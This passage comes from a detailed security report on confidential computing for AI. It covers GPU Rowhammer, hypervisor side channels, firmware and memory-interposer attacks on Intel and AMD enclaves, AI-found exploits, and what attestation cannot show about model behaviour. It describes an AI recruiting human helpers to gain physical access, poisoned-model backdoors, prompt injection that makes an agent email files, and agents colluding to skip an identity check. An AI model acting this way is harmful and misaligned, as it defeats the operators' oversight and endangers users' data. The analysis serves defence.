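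NVIDIA now advises customers to use both protections. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, passed this advice on to its members and warned that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem. Using both should stop most takeovers, but not the crashes. A complete fix probably needs future memory chips with stronger error correction or a counter for each row.

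The A6000 is the only card model on which Lin and colleagues tested takeovers with error correction enabled. The Next Web incorrectly reports such takeovers on all four models. The researchers rented the other three from a cloud provider that gave them no way to enable error correction, so its other customers may be unable to enable it either.

The most valuable AI models mostly run on data-centre GPUs, which use a different type of memory called HBM. The team found no flips in its one HBM card, an A30, or in newer workstation cards. The Next Web also raises the possibility of takeovers on the A100, an older data-centre GPU. Its error correction has the same weakness against triple flips, but an attacker would first have to cause some, and NVIDIA says the team's patterns caused none in the type of HBM that many A100s use. The newer chips may be immune, or they may have a better defence that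 would take a cleverer pattern to defeat. GPU Rowhammer went from eight flips to a broken defence in about a year, so it would be unwise to rely on their being immune.

### Watching a protected machine from the hypervisor

A confidential virtual machine still shares the processor's cache, a small fast memory for recently used data, with the hypervisor. The hypervisor also manages the machine's memory. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used the shared cache and the hypervisor's control over memory to recover what people typed to a language model running inside Intel's TDX.

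Before a model processes a prompt, the serving program splits the text into tokens and looks up each token's number in a large table. The entries for "Hello" and "World" are in different places, so an attacker who knows the table's layout and sees which places the program reads can reconstruct the words without decrypting anything. TDX has a legitimate function that lets the hypervisor temporarily block parts of a machine's memory, and the hypervisor is notified when the machine next tries to use a blocked part. Timing measurements on the cache then narrow the location to 64 bytes.

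Mapping the table took about six hours, but the map stays valid until the serving program restarts. The researchers then tested two small models, first with 500 ordinary questions and then with 500 invented personal profiles.

| What the host recovered | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
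| Complete credit card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| US Social Security numbers | 90.8% | 99.8% |

Another language model cleaned up the raw output for the questions, but the profile figures count only exact matches in the uncleaned output. The user would hardly notice the delay, since splitting a question into tokens under observation took between a sixteenth and a third of a second.

A protected GPU would not have helped, because this step normally runs on the main processor. The attacker needs only the model's vocabulary, not its weights, and the vocabulary is public for most open models and for many private ones built on them. However, the tests used one serving program, llama.cpp, on a machine with a single processor core. A busy service that handles many prompts at once would probably leave a trail that is harder to interpret. In the running example, the attack would expose customers'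 questions but not the weights of the company's model.

Neither chip maker promised new hardware in response. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a security announcement, states that developers can prevent such leaks in software inside the protected machine. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) says the techniques are known, documented and outside the threat model of AMD's SEV-SNP, and likewise advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. The attack's exact methods are specific to Intel, so AMD was responding to the general type of attack.

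Intel is right that software can close this leak. Hornetz and colleagues built a replacement for the token table that is read in the same pattern whatever the text, and the lookups still took far less time than generating the answer. But every developer has to know about the problem and look for similar ones elsewhere in their code. Hornetz and colleagues say on their website for the attack that they notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. A smaller company that installs a standard serving program on a rented TDX machine may never have heard of the attack.

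Hardware countermeasures have a mixed record too. A hypervisor learns far more about a protected machine if it can pause it after every instruction, so Intel added a defence against this to TDX and then strengthened it. *TDXploit* describes a flaw in the strengthened defence that let attackers pause a machine after each instruction with more than 99.99% accuracy, better than they could manage with no defence.

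### Changing the machine from below

TDXRay only reads, and it gets its information indirectly. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that an attacker who controlled both the start-up firmware and the hypervisor on AMD's processors could read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation, using only software.

AMD's protection depends on the page-ownership table described earlier. When the server starts, the security processor, AMD's root of trust, fills the table with safe values. The table is in ordinary main memory, so the values travel across the chip's internal network, which AMD calls Infinity Fabric. The motherboard maker's firmware sets up some of the routes on that network. AMD doesn't trust this firmware, so the security processor checks the result.

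The check had a gap because malicious firmware could leave the routes unlocked. The hypervisor could then divert the security processor's writes that were meant to put safe values in the table. The security processor reported a successful start, even though the table still held whatever the attacker had put there.

With the table under their control, the researchers turned on a debug mode in which the hypervisor can ask the security processor for decrypted memory. A customer would normally see this setting in the attestation, so the researchers switched it on after attestation. The setting is encrypted, and each attempt to change it had a 50% chance of working. Over 1,006 trials, they needed an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. Forging an attestation worked every time. In the running example, the key service would receive a flawless report from a tampered machine and send that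 machine the weight key.

Schlüter and colleagues tested one server with a current Zen 5 processor. They didn't test the two earlier generations because they had no suitable board. They also didn't try the attack in a commercial cloud, where providers restrict changes to firmware and a mistake could have ruined someone else's machine. They told AMD in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged the flaw, now tracked as CVE-2025-54510. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* dates the public disclosure to April 2026.

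AMD can close the gap in firmware by having the security processor confirm the lock before it starts. More fundamentally, the network applies routes meant for devices to the security processor's memory writes. The researchers couldn't tell whether correcting this would take a small change or a new generation of chips.

Fabricked is one of several recent software attacks on SEV-SNP:

- Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, found another way to misdirect the security processor through the same internal network. They tricked it into writing values of the attacker's choice.
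- Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026), in *StackWarp*, used a feature of AMD's processor cores to shift the place where a protected program keeps its temporary data, which undermines the integrity of what it computes.
- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone could extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of third-generation EPYC processors.

That last attack also defeats the usual remedy of accepting only patched machines, at least for the affected chip. AMD derives a chip's attestation key from a root secret and the chip's firmware version, so that customers can refuse machines with old firmware. Someone with the root secret can calculate the key for any version, so a vulnerable machine can falsely attest that it is up to date.

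Intel's TDX has had serious flaws as well. The February 2026 review of TDX 1.5 by Google and Intel found five vulnerabilities. The worst, CVE-2025-30513, let a malicious host put a virtual machine into debug mode while moving it to another server and then read everything in it. Fabricked led to much the same outcome through a different mistake. Intel fixed the flaws in an update to the TDX module.

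The reviewers got little from conventional tools that scan code for errors, and they also tried using language models. Google and Intel's earlier review of version 1.0 had found several vulnerabilities, as had a separate review of version 1.5 by Microsoft and Intel. Repeated reviews are a good sign about Intel's process, but each new team has so far found something the previous ones missed.

The smaller number of attacks like Fabricked on TDX does not show that it is safer than SEV-SNP. Schlüter and colleagues looked at Intel first but gave up because its mechanism for checking the internal network is secret. They chose AMD partly because it had published much of the relevant code.

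### A device on the memory connections

In 2025 researchers announced three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that put a small circuit board called an interposer between a server's processor and its memory modules. People used to think such attacks required a well-funded laboratory, and earlier estimates of the equipment's cost were around $170,000. Battering RAM's interposer cost about $50, and the equipment for WireTap and TEE.fail cost under $1,000 each.

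*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* traces all three attacks to the same design choice, deterministic encryption. With this kind of encryption, the same data encrypted with the same key at the same memory address always gives the same result. Someone watching an address can therefore tell when an old value has come back, without knowing what it is.

This lets an attacker read secrets that a program handles in small pieces. If the piece stored at an address can take only 16 values, the attacker needs a dictionary of just 16 encrypted versions to read it. A block of 16 unpredictable bytes has 2¹²⁸ possible values, too many for a dictionary, so model weights are fairly hard to read this way. But the code that makes digital signatures often handles its secret in small pieces, and the most valuable secret to steal on such a server is the attestation key.

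WireTap read the memory traffic of Intel servers with older DDR4 memory and extracted an attestation key from SGX, Intel's earlier trusted execution environment. Battering RAM redirected memory addresses so that an attacker could capture encrypted data and put it back later, and it worked against both SGX and SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) described both attacks as specific to its third-generation Xeon platforms, which meant that newer Intel servers might still have been safe.

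In October 2025, TEE.fail, developed mainly at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers. It extracts attestation keys from Intel machines with SGX and TDX. It also works against AMD's Zen 5 processors, which have a newer feature that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. The feature only blocks software, and an interposer reads the encrypted data directly from the wires.

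### How a stolen CPU key undermines a GPU

TEE.fail showed that the protection of AI work on NVIDIA's GPUs can be defeated without breaking the GPUs themselves. A customer has to check a report from the GPU and another from the CPU, and only the CPU's report shows that the virtual machine controlling the GPU is protected.

An attacker with a stolen processor key can run the serving software in an ordinary virtual machine, where the host can read everything, and sign a false report that the machine is confidential. Even a genuine GPU report doesn't prevent this, because the GPU cannot independently verify what kind of machine it is connected to. Researchers ran GPU work entirely outside any trusted execution environment and still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

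The attacker also doesn't need to touch the customer's server. They can buy their own, extract its key at home and use it to vouch for a different machine. Guards at the data centre can't prevent this if the key service accepts any genuine Intel chip. Intel suggests a partial solution in which platform owners can show during attestation which machines they control. A key service could then refuse a chip that doesn't belong to the cloud provider it expects, but it would still have to trust that provider with the chips.

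### Are these attacks out of scope?

AMD and Intel continued to treat physical attacks as out of scope after these results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail.

Early versions of SGX used encryption that changed with every write, so repeated values looked different each time. The extra records and checks this required made it practical only for a small area of memory, on the order of a hundred megabytes. A server for large models needs to protect hundreds of gigabytes, and Intel gave up the stronger scheme to cover that much memory. Intel offers an integrity mode on newer Xeons that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but it doesn't stop attacks like TEE.fail, whose interposer only reads.

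The researchers object to guarantees that exclude physical access because customers buy this protection largely to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine, and that party can open it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the technology's purpose as separating the party that runs a chip from the party that secures it and the party whose data is on it. A guarantee that excludes physical access protects against the provider's software and remote administrators, but not against the provider as a company.

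The objection seems right about what customers think they are buying, but how much it matters depends on the provider. At a large cloud company, an employee would have to get an interposer into a guarded hall, shut down a server, install the device and avoid the cameras. That is much harder than misusing a password, so protection that forces a rogue administrator to do it is worth paying for. If the provider itself is the threat, or a government can compel it to cooperate, the attacker controls the locks and cameras. The same is true of a small company that rents out a few racks, and of any server held by someone who wants the model on it.

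The exclusion of side channels is harder to defend, because a cloud operator can run TDXRay without physical access to the machine, using the same control of the hypervisor that TDX is supposed to withstand. Hornetz and colleagues point out that application developers, who have to provide the defence, have lacked practical tools even to measure what their programs leak. Customers should probably assume that the chip makers' promise covers the contents of memory, but that a determined host can learn something about how a program uses it.

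The table lists the main attacks in rough order of the access they need.

| Attack | Target | Access needed | Result | Response and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | NVIDIA A6000 | A program on the GPU | Eight flips; one cut a model's accuracy to 0.1% | NVIDIA advises error correction, which stops it |
| GPUBreach | NVIDIA A6000 | A program on the GPU | Control of the host, even with the IOMMU on | Error correction stops it |
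| GPUThor | NVIDIA A6000 with error correction | A program on the GPU | Crashes about hourly; control of the host after four days' preparation | NVIDIA advises error correction plus IOMMU; a full fix needs new memory chips |
| TDXRay | Intel TDX | Hypervisor | 57–63% of short prompts recovered perfectly | Intel and AMD leave it to developers; a safer token table works |
| CVE-2025-30513 | Intel TDX 1.5 | Hypervisor | Full access to a virtual machine during a move | Intel fixed it |
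| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Full access in 1.59 ms on average; attestation forged every time | AMD acknowledged it; firmware can check the lock |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Interposer, under $1,000 | Stolen attestation key | Out of scope for Intel |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Interposer, about $50 | Captured and replayed memory | Out of scope; Intel's integrity mode helps on newer chips |
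| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Interposer, under $1,000 | Stolen attestation keys; NVIDIA's GPU attestation undermined | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |

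## What changes when the attacker is a capable AI?

Teams of specialists developed the attacks on NVIDIA's GPUs and on Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments, and few people have the skills for such work. An attacker has to pay for those skills and for the time needed to find a flaw, write code that exploits it and adapt that code to a particular machine. In 2026 AI made all of this work much cheaper. It has had far less effect on the cost of other steps, such as getting a device into a guarded building.

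### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it released at first only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user asked it to.

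Most of the flaws described are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

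Mythos Preview also found logic errors, in which the code permits something its designers meant to forbid, such as logging in without a password. These errors matter a great deal for a root of trust because a skipped signature check usually doesn't crash anything, so older tools that detect crashes by feeding a program random input tend to miss it.

The larger advance was in writing exploits. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the sandbox that normally surrounds this part of the browser, so those exploits would not have taken over a computer by themselves. Mythos Preview also found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. With no defences removed, and no human involvement after the initial request, it wrote an exploit that gave anyone on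 the internet full control of a server running a common file-sharing service.

Two other results are directly relevant to firmware. Many vendors keep their source code private, but the model could reconstruct plausible source code from a finished program and search that for flaws. Anthropic used this method to find firmware flaws that gave full control of smartphones. The model was also good at exploiting flaws that developers had already fixed. Given 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, it picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

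After several thousand scans, the model still had no working remote exploit for the Linux kernel, because the kernel's overlapping defences stopped each one. It also found a memory error in a hypervisor that an attacker could easily use to put the host out of service, but it couldn't turn the error into a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences which merely make an attack tedious will weaken, because a model can do the tedious work, while hard barriers will keep their value. One of their examples of a hard barrier is loading the kernel at a random place in memory. That seems an odd choice, and read-only memory is a better one, because the model repeatedly got past the random placement by using a second flaw to learn the kernel's location.

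Anthropic benefits when people think its models are powerful, but outside tests also point to stronger attack capabilities. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* compared about fifteen benchmarks and found a major advance in exploit development. However, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

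### Since April

*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by November an unreleased OpenAI model had found and exploited 948 distinct flaws in the Linux kernel. Each gave administrator rights to someone who could already run a program on the machine. The scan cost about $1.2 million, or $1,280 per flaw. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) adds that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public, which leaves more than 600 that were not under public discussion.

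A company can keep such a model to itself, but anyone can download open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run, and their safeguards are easy to bypass, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In June, the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies jointly warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*).

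The gap of about half a year between private and freely available models is short compared with the time firmware fixes take to reach deployed machines. If a private model finds a flaw today, a freely available one will probably be able to find it before many servers have the fix.

### Hypervisors, roots of trust and chips

The evidence that AI can find flaws below the operating system is already strong for hypervisors but thinner further down the stack. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) lists three flaws in the Hyper-V hypervisor that the company's AI system found while working alongside its security teams. Each could have let an attacker run code, and Microsoft fixed them in June. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, describes an OpenAI model that found new hypervisor flaws with little help but couldn't build a reliable attack from the processor's own flaws.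 The model needed a person mainly to reboot the machine by hand. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, found flaws in firmware using much the same AI-agent workflow that they used on Windows drivers and the Linux kernel.

In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search for security flaws in about 72,000 lines of firmware and chip design from three open root-of-trust projects, Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. One agent summarised each project's design, others searched one file each, another tried to refute their findings, and another wrote tests to demonstrate the flaws that remained. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security flaws.

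The human work was limited to describing the threats to each project in at most 90 lines, selecting the files and judging the results. The agents did the searching and testing, at a cost of $8 to $180 per scan.

The figure of 64 overstates the number of separate flaws, because 37 of the findings came from nine scans of the same Caliptra firmware and MacDonald and colleagues did not remove repeats. Some findings concerned missing safeguards that would matter only if the attacker had a further capability, such as physical access. When more than one maintainer judged the same finding, they agreed on whether it counted only 51% of the time.

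The agents also missed many flaws. Caliptra's developers had fixed 34 known security flaws after the training data of the two Gemini models ended. The agents found 17 of these running on Gemini 4 Argon and 10 running on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Five of the confirmed findings were in OpenTitan's chip design. Engineers describe a chip in something like a programming language, so a model can read a design much as it reads software. *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026) found that a model recognised known types of weakness well but reported flaws in sound designs, and sometimes failed to repair flaws it had correctly identified.

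A finished commercial processor is harder to study because its maker usually keeps the design secret, so researchers have to work out its behaviour by experiment. In *ProcReverser*, Lyu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do this on processors accessible over a network. People wrote 26 questions about features that matter for Spectre attacks, in which a processor leaks data through work it starts early and then discards. The agents designed the experiments, wrote the programs and interpreted the measurements. On one commercial chip, 81% of their attempts at the 16 questions with known answers were correct.

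*uGen* (Roy Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents wrote working code for known attacks of this kind, in one case for $1.25 in under four minutes. The agents relied heavily on expert material. In one set of tests, a single agent without it failed all ten times, while the complete system succeeded in seven of ten. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may need less help.

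Neither project found a new processor flaw. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) comes closer, using agents to propose and test new side channels, but it studies leaks through the operating system. New attacks on finished processors still come from specialist groups such as VUSec, which disclosed one affecting Intel, AMD and Arm chips in September (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). So there is little published evidence that AI can find new flaws in finished chips, but more evidence that it can do much of the laboratory work around such a discovery.

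### What happens to layered defences

Operators usually rely on several layers, so an intruder who escapes a sandbox still faces a hypervisor and then a hardware check. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each of three layers, independently. The chance of breaking all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If AI raises the chance to 50% per layer, the chance of breaking all three rises to 12.5%. A fivefold increase per layer therefore makes a full breach 125 times as likely.

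AI can raise an attacker's chance of success without making them more skilled, because it lets them make many attempts with little effort. Someone with a 10% chance per attempt has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts.

Real layers are rarely independent, because they share code. Linux often runs inside the virtual machine, on the host and on the management controller. EDK II, the source of the 18-year-old flaw CVE-2026-97631, supplies start-up firmware for both physical and virtual machines. The table includes a case where half of each layer's chance of failing comes from one flaw that all three share, and a defence whose third layer doesn't weaken with the others.

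| Three layers | 10% chance per layer | 50% chance per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| Half of each layer's risk comes from a shared flaw | 5.0% | 27.8% |
| Independent, but the third layer stays at 5% | 0.05% | 1.25% |

With that much shared code, three layers at 10% are only twice as good as one. A single layer that stays strong helps far more, because the chance of complete failure cannot exceed that layer's own 5% chance of failure.

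A layer may stay strong against a capable AI if it contains few flaws. Suppose a large layer has 50 exploitable flaws, while a small one has an 80% chance of having none and a 20% chance of having one. An attacker with a 1% chance of finding each flaw has about a 40% chance of breaking the large layer and a 0.2% chance of breaking the small one. If AI raises the chance of finding each flaw to 10%, those figures rise to 99.5% and 2%. Even an attacker who finds every flaw has only a 20% chance of breaking the small layer, because there is an 80% chance that it has no flaws.

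Current roots of trust may not be that free of flaws. Caliptra's core firmware has only about 37,000 lines, yet MacDonald and colleagues counted 34 fixes, all dated from April to October 2026. Five of the flaws have CVE numbers, and some of the others were in features still under development. A small codebase makes a thorough search practical, but someone still has to do it and fix the flaws.

### What stays hard from a distance

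A remote AI has no physical access to the machine, so it can't attach a device to the memory connections. It can't rewrite code in read-only memory or restore a burnt fuse, whatever software it controls. It also can't simply copy a key that the chip never releases to software.

These barriers depend on good design. An attacker can exploit a flaw in read-only code without changing the code. An intruder who controls the operating system may be able to use the TPM to sign or decrypt data for as long as the intrusion lasts, even though the key stays in the chip. A key may also be less secure than its maker intended. For example, researchers extracted the root secret of third-generation EPYC processors with software alone.

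Low-level attacks also tend to crash machines while the attacker is still working out the details. An AI can avoid this by practising on a rented server with the same processor, which is cheap to do. On the target itself, a crash may alert the operator, and the attack can't resume until a person restarts the machine, although the AI might be able to restart it if it also controls the management controller.

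An AI might also persuade or pay people to act for it. A technician could plug in a device after receiving a convincing message from a supposed manager, and a freelancer could accept a job without knowing who was offering it. An attack like TEE.fail makes this more worrying, because the accomplice could carry it out at home on a server bought for the purpose. Carlini and colleagues tested their model on code, not people, so their results don't show how well it could recruit helpers. The AI would need money, and its helpers could make mistakes or go to the police. Physical access is still an obstacle for an attacker that exists only as software, but operators shouldn't assume it is impossible.

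### Who gets there first

Defenders can use the same tools, and they have some advantages. They can search code before they release it. Three root-of-trust projects already run Mjolnir on proposed changes, and it checked more than 800 in four months. Defenders also know what their code is supposed to do. When MacDonald and colleagues withheld the threat description from the agents, the share of findings that maintainers confirmed fell from 100% to 76%. Caliptra publishes most of this information, so attackers can read it too, but Intel and AMD can search their private designs with knowledge that outsiders lack. *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing* (Manoharan, 2026) announced that Intel has started to use Mythos Preview to look for flaws.

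Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, after a difficult transition. They compare language models to fuzzers, the tools that feed programs random input. People once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, but they are now a standard part of defence. The comparison is reasonable for software that developers can update quickly.

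Defenders must also fix the flaws that AI finds. When Anthropic published its results, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that were public, but not yet in users' browsers, into working exploits for about $1,000 each. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) describes researchers racing to repair an AI-discovered flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, while details leaked and attempted attacks surged. Attackers have far longer to exploit firmware flaws, as with the one in EDK II.

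Defenders also can't assume that their search will find everything an attacker's search would. Mjolnir's five scans of the same Caliptra firmware with the same model found 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one scan, an average of about three per scan. A defender who had run four scans and fixed every result could therefore expect an attacker's fifth scan to find about three more. Repeated scans with several models would narrow this gap, and at these prices a manufacturer can afford hundreds of scans.

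The best time to run them is before a factory makes the chip. According to *SecRTL-Bench* (2026), a flaw found late may require design changes, new testing or even a new production run. Customers who have the faulty chip may never get a repair. A server bought in 2026 and used for five years will face the models of 2031. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, anyone will be able to run the equivalent of today's best public model for more than four of those years.

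AI probably favours defenders while hardware is still being designed, provided they use it thoroughly, and attackers once the hardware is in service. Most of the servers that will run AI models over the next few years have chips that were designed before such AI tools existed.

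## What can hardware checks say about an AI model's behaviour?

An AI that attacks a server from outside has to get past the hardware's checks, but an AI model that is itself the approved program has already passed them. Suppose the server in the running example also hashes the company's model weights and includes that hash in its attestation. The key service then knows exactly which firmware, operating system and model the server has loaded. The attestation would look just as good in each of these cases:

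- The model has learned aims that its developers didn't intend.
- Someone slipped poisoned examples into the training data, so the model writes insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain bank. The weights were already bad when the company first hashed them, so the company's list of approved values contains the hash of the bad weights.
- The model works as intended until it reads a web page with hidden instructions to email the user's files to a stranger. The page arrives hours after start-up and doesn't change any file that the server measured.

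*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, places all three outside the hardware's protection. A trusted execution environment will faithfully run a misaligned agent, and a poisoned model will pass attestation. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) likewise states that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity".

Ordinary programs have this problem too, but less severely. The flaw in EDK II went unnoticed for 18 years in firmware whose hashes anyone could check. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) therefore overstates what attestation shows about ordinary code when it argues that attesting fixed code that always takes the same path amounts to attesting its behaviour. The paper contrasts such code with agents, whose paths nobody can specify in advance. The more important difference is that an engineer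 can read a program and work out what it will do with an input nobody has tried, which nobody can yet do reliably with a model's billions of weights. Randomness is a lesser difficulty, because a model can be set to give the same answer to the same prompt every time.

Measuring more of the system helps a little. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest including an agent's tools in the start-up measurement, so that others can confirm it has no extra ones, but they point out that harmless tools can be harmful in combination. For example, an agent with one tool that reads files and another that sends email can leak a customer list, even if both tools are the approved versions.

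### Proof that a filter ran

Hardware can't certify that an answer is safe, but it can provide evidence that the answer went through a particular safety check. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system for users who talk to someone else's agent online and have only the developer's word that it has a safety filter, or guardrail. It works like this:

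1. The developer loads a public program, which contains the filter, into a trusted execution environment. The hardware measures this program.
2. The developer then adds the private agent, which the hardware does not measure. All the agent's inputs, outputs and tool requests have to go through the public program.
3. When the agent answers a question, the program hashes the question and the answer. The hardware signs a report containing this hash and the program's measurement.
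4. The user works out the expected measurement from the public code and compares it with the report, then checks that the hash matches the conversation.

If everything matches, the user knows that the answer came through the published filter code, without the developer having to reveal how the agent works. Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed report in 100 and the answer in another 100, and the user's check detected every change. These results mostly confirm that they implemented the hashing and signing correctly.

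Running inside the protected environment made the filters and the agent's answers 25–38% slower, though these percentages are rough because the times varied so much. In one test, a typical answer took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Signing a report added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much, about $138 a month instead of $7.50, mainly because the whole system has to fit in memory, but a business could still afford it.

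The agent's model and the safety filter's model both ran outside the protected environment. The program called them over the internet, using GPT-5.1 for the agent and Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, for the filter. The signed report therefore shows that the program called an outside service for a verdict, but not that the service ran Llama Guard 3. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services. Running the filter's model on an attested GPU would close this gap but cost more.

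A valid proof can still mislead people. Filters make mistakes, and in these tests Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, while 41% of those it flagged were safe. Because the filter's code is public, a dishonest developer can also test harmful wording on a copy until they find some that it lets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gives false advice alongside a genuine proof. And if a flaw in the public program lets the agent run commands inside the protected environment, the agent can bypass the filter after the hardware has measured it. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to add only text prompts, not code.

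Their demonstration on the messaging service Telegram has a further weakness, because the signed data includes the agent's answer but not the user's question. The answer "No, don't do that" could pass the filter as a reply to one question and be dangerous as a reply to another. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the system as proof of safety, and their error rates support that warning.

### Records of what an agent did

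A filter checks an answer before it goes out, while a record of the agent's actions lets someone investigate afterwards, provided the agent's own software hasn't falsified it. Sokolov compares such a record to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and hardware attestation to a flight recorder that somebody else built and sealed. The proposal uses both. Each record lists what the agent did, who authorised it and the outcome, and a signed hardware report covers a hash of the outcome.

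An auditor then checks the record to see whether the action was authorised, and the attestation to see whether the machine was in the expected state. The most revealing case is an authorised action on a machine that fails attestation. For example, the record may show that a manager approved a payment, while the hardware report shows that the server had loaded a different model from the one the company claims to use.

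Sokolov's experiment, described earlier, used no real security chip, and the agent's record was invented. That record was always authorised, so the experiment covered only three of the nine possible combinations of verdicts.

Even with real hardware, the auditor often couldn't repeat the agent's work. Models often choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question again may produce a different answer. Fixing the random numbers may not be enough, because GPUs can add the same figures in a different order, which can change how the results are rounded. The signature ties an answer to a machine in a known state, but it doesn't show that the answer was the only one the model could have given.

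*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Omega that ran on real AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Omega puts agents at the lowest of three privilege levels inside a confidential virtual machine. Software at a higher level compares each request with a written policy and records the request in a log that the agent can't edit. Keeping the policy outside the model is sensible because agents don't always follow their instructions. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment by other researchers in which two agents agreed to skip an identity check that their instructions required.

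Bodea and colleagues assume that a component that has passed the checks behaves as its measurement implies. This assumption is the weak point for a language model, because the model's measurement implies so little about how it will behave. Omega can still block a forbidden connection, regardless of why the model requested it. But a misleading summary of a medical file breaks no rule about files or connections, so the log would record it as normal work.

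In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) use "attestation" to mean a check on an agent's behaviour. The check compares the agent's file and network activity with limits for its task, but ordinary software monitors that activity.

### Attesting a test result

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the model that passed a developer's pre-release tests is the one they are using. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted execution environment to let them check. The developer submits the encrypted model and an auditor submits the encrypted test. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the test questions, so the developer can't train the model on them. The hardware signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test. When a customer later uses the model, another signed statement links the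 reply to a model with the same hash.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as the GPU. They expect GPUs with a confidential mode to reduce the overhead to about five times.

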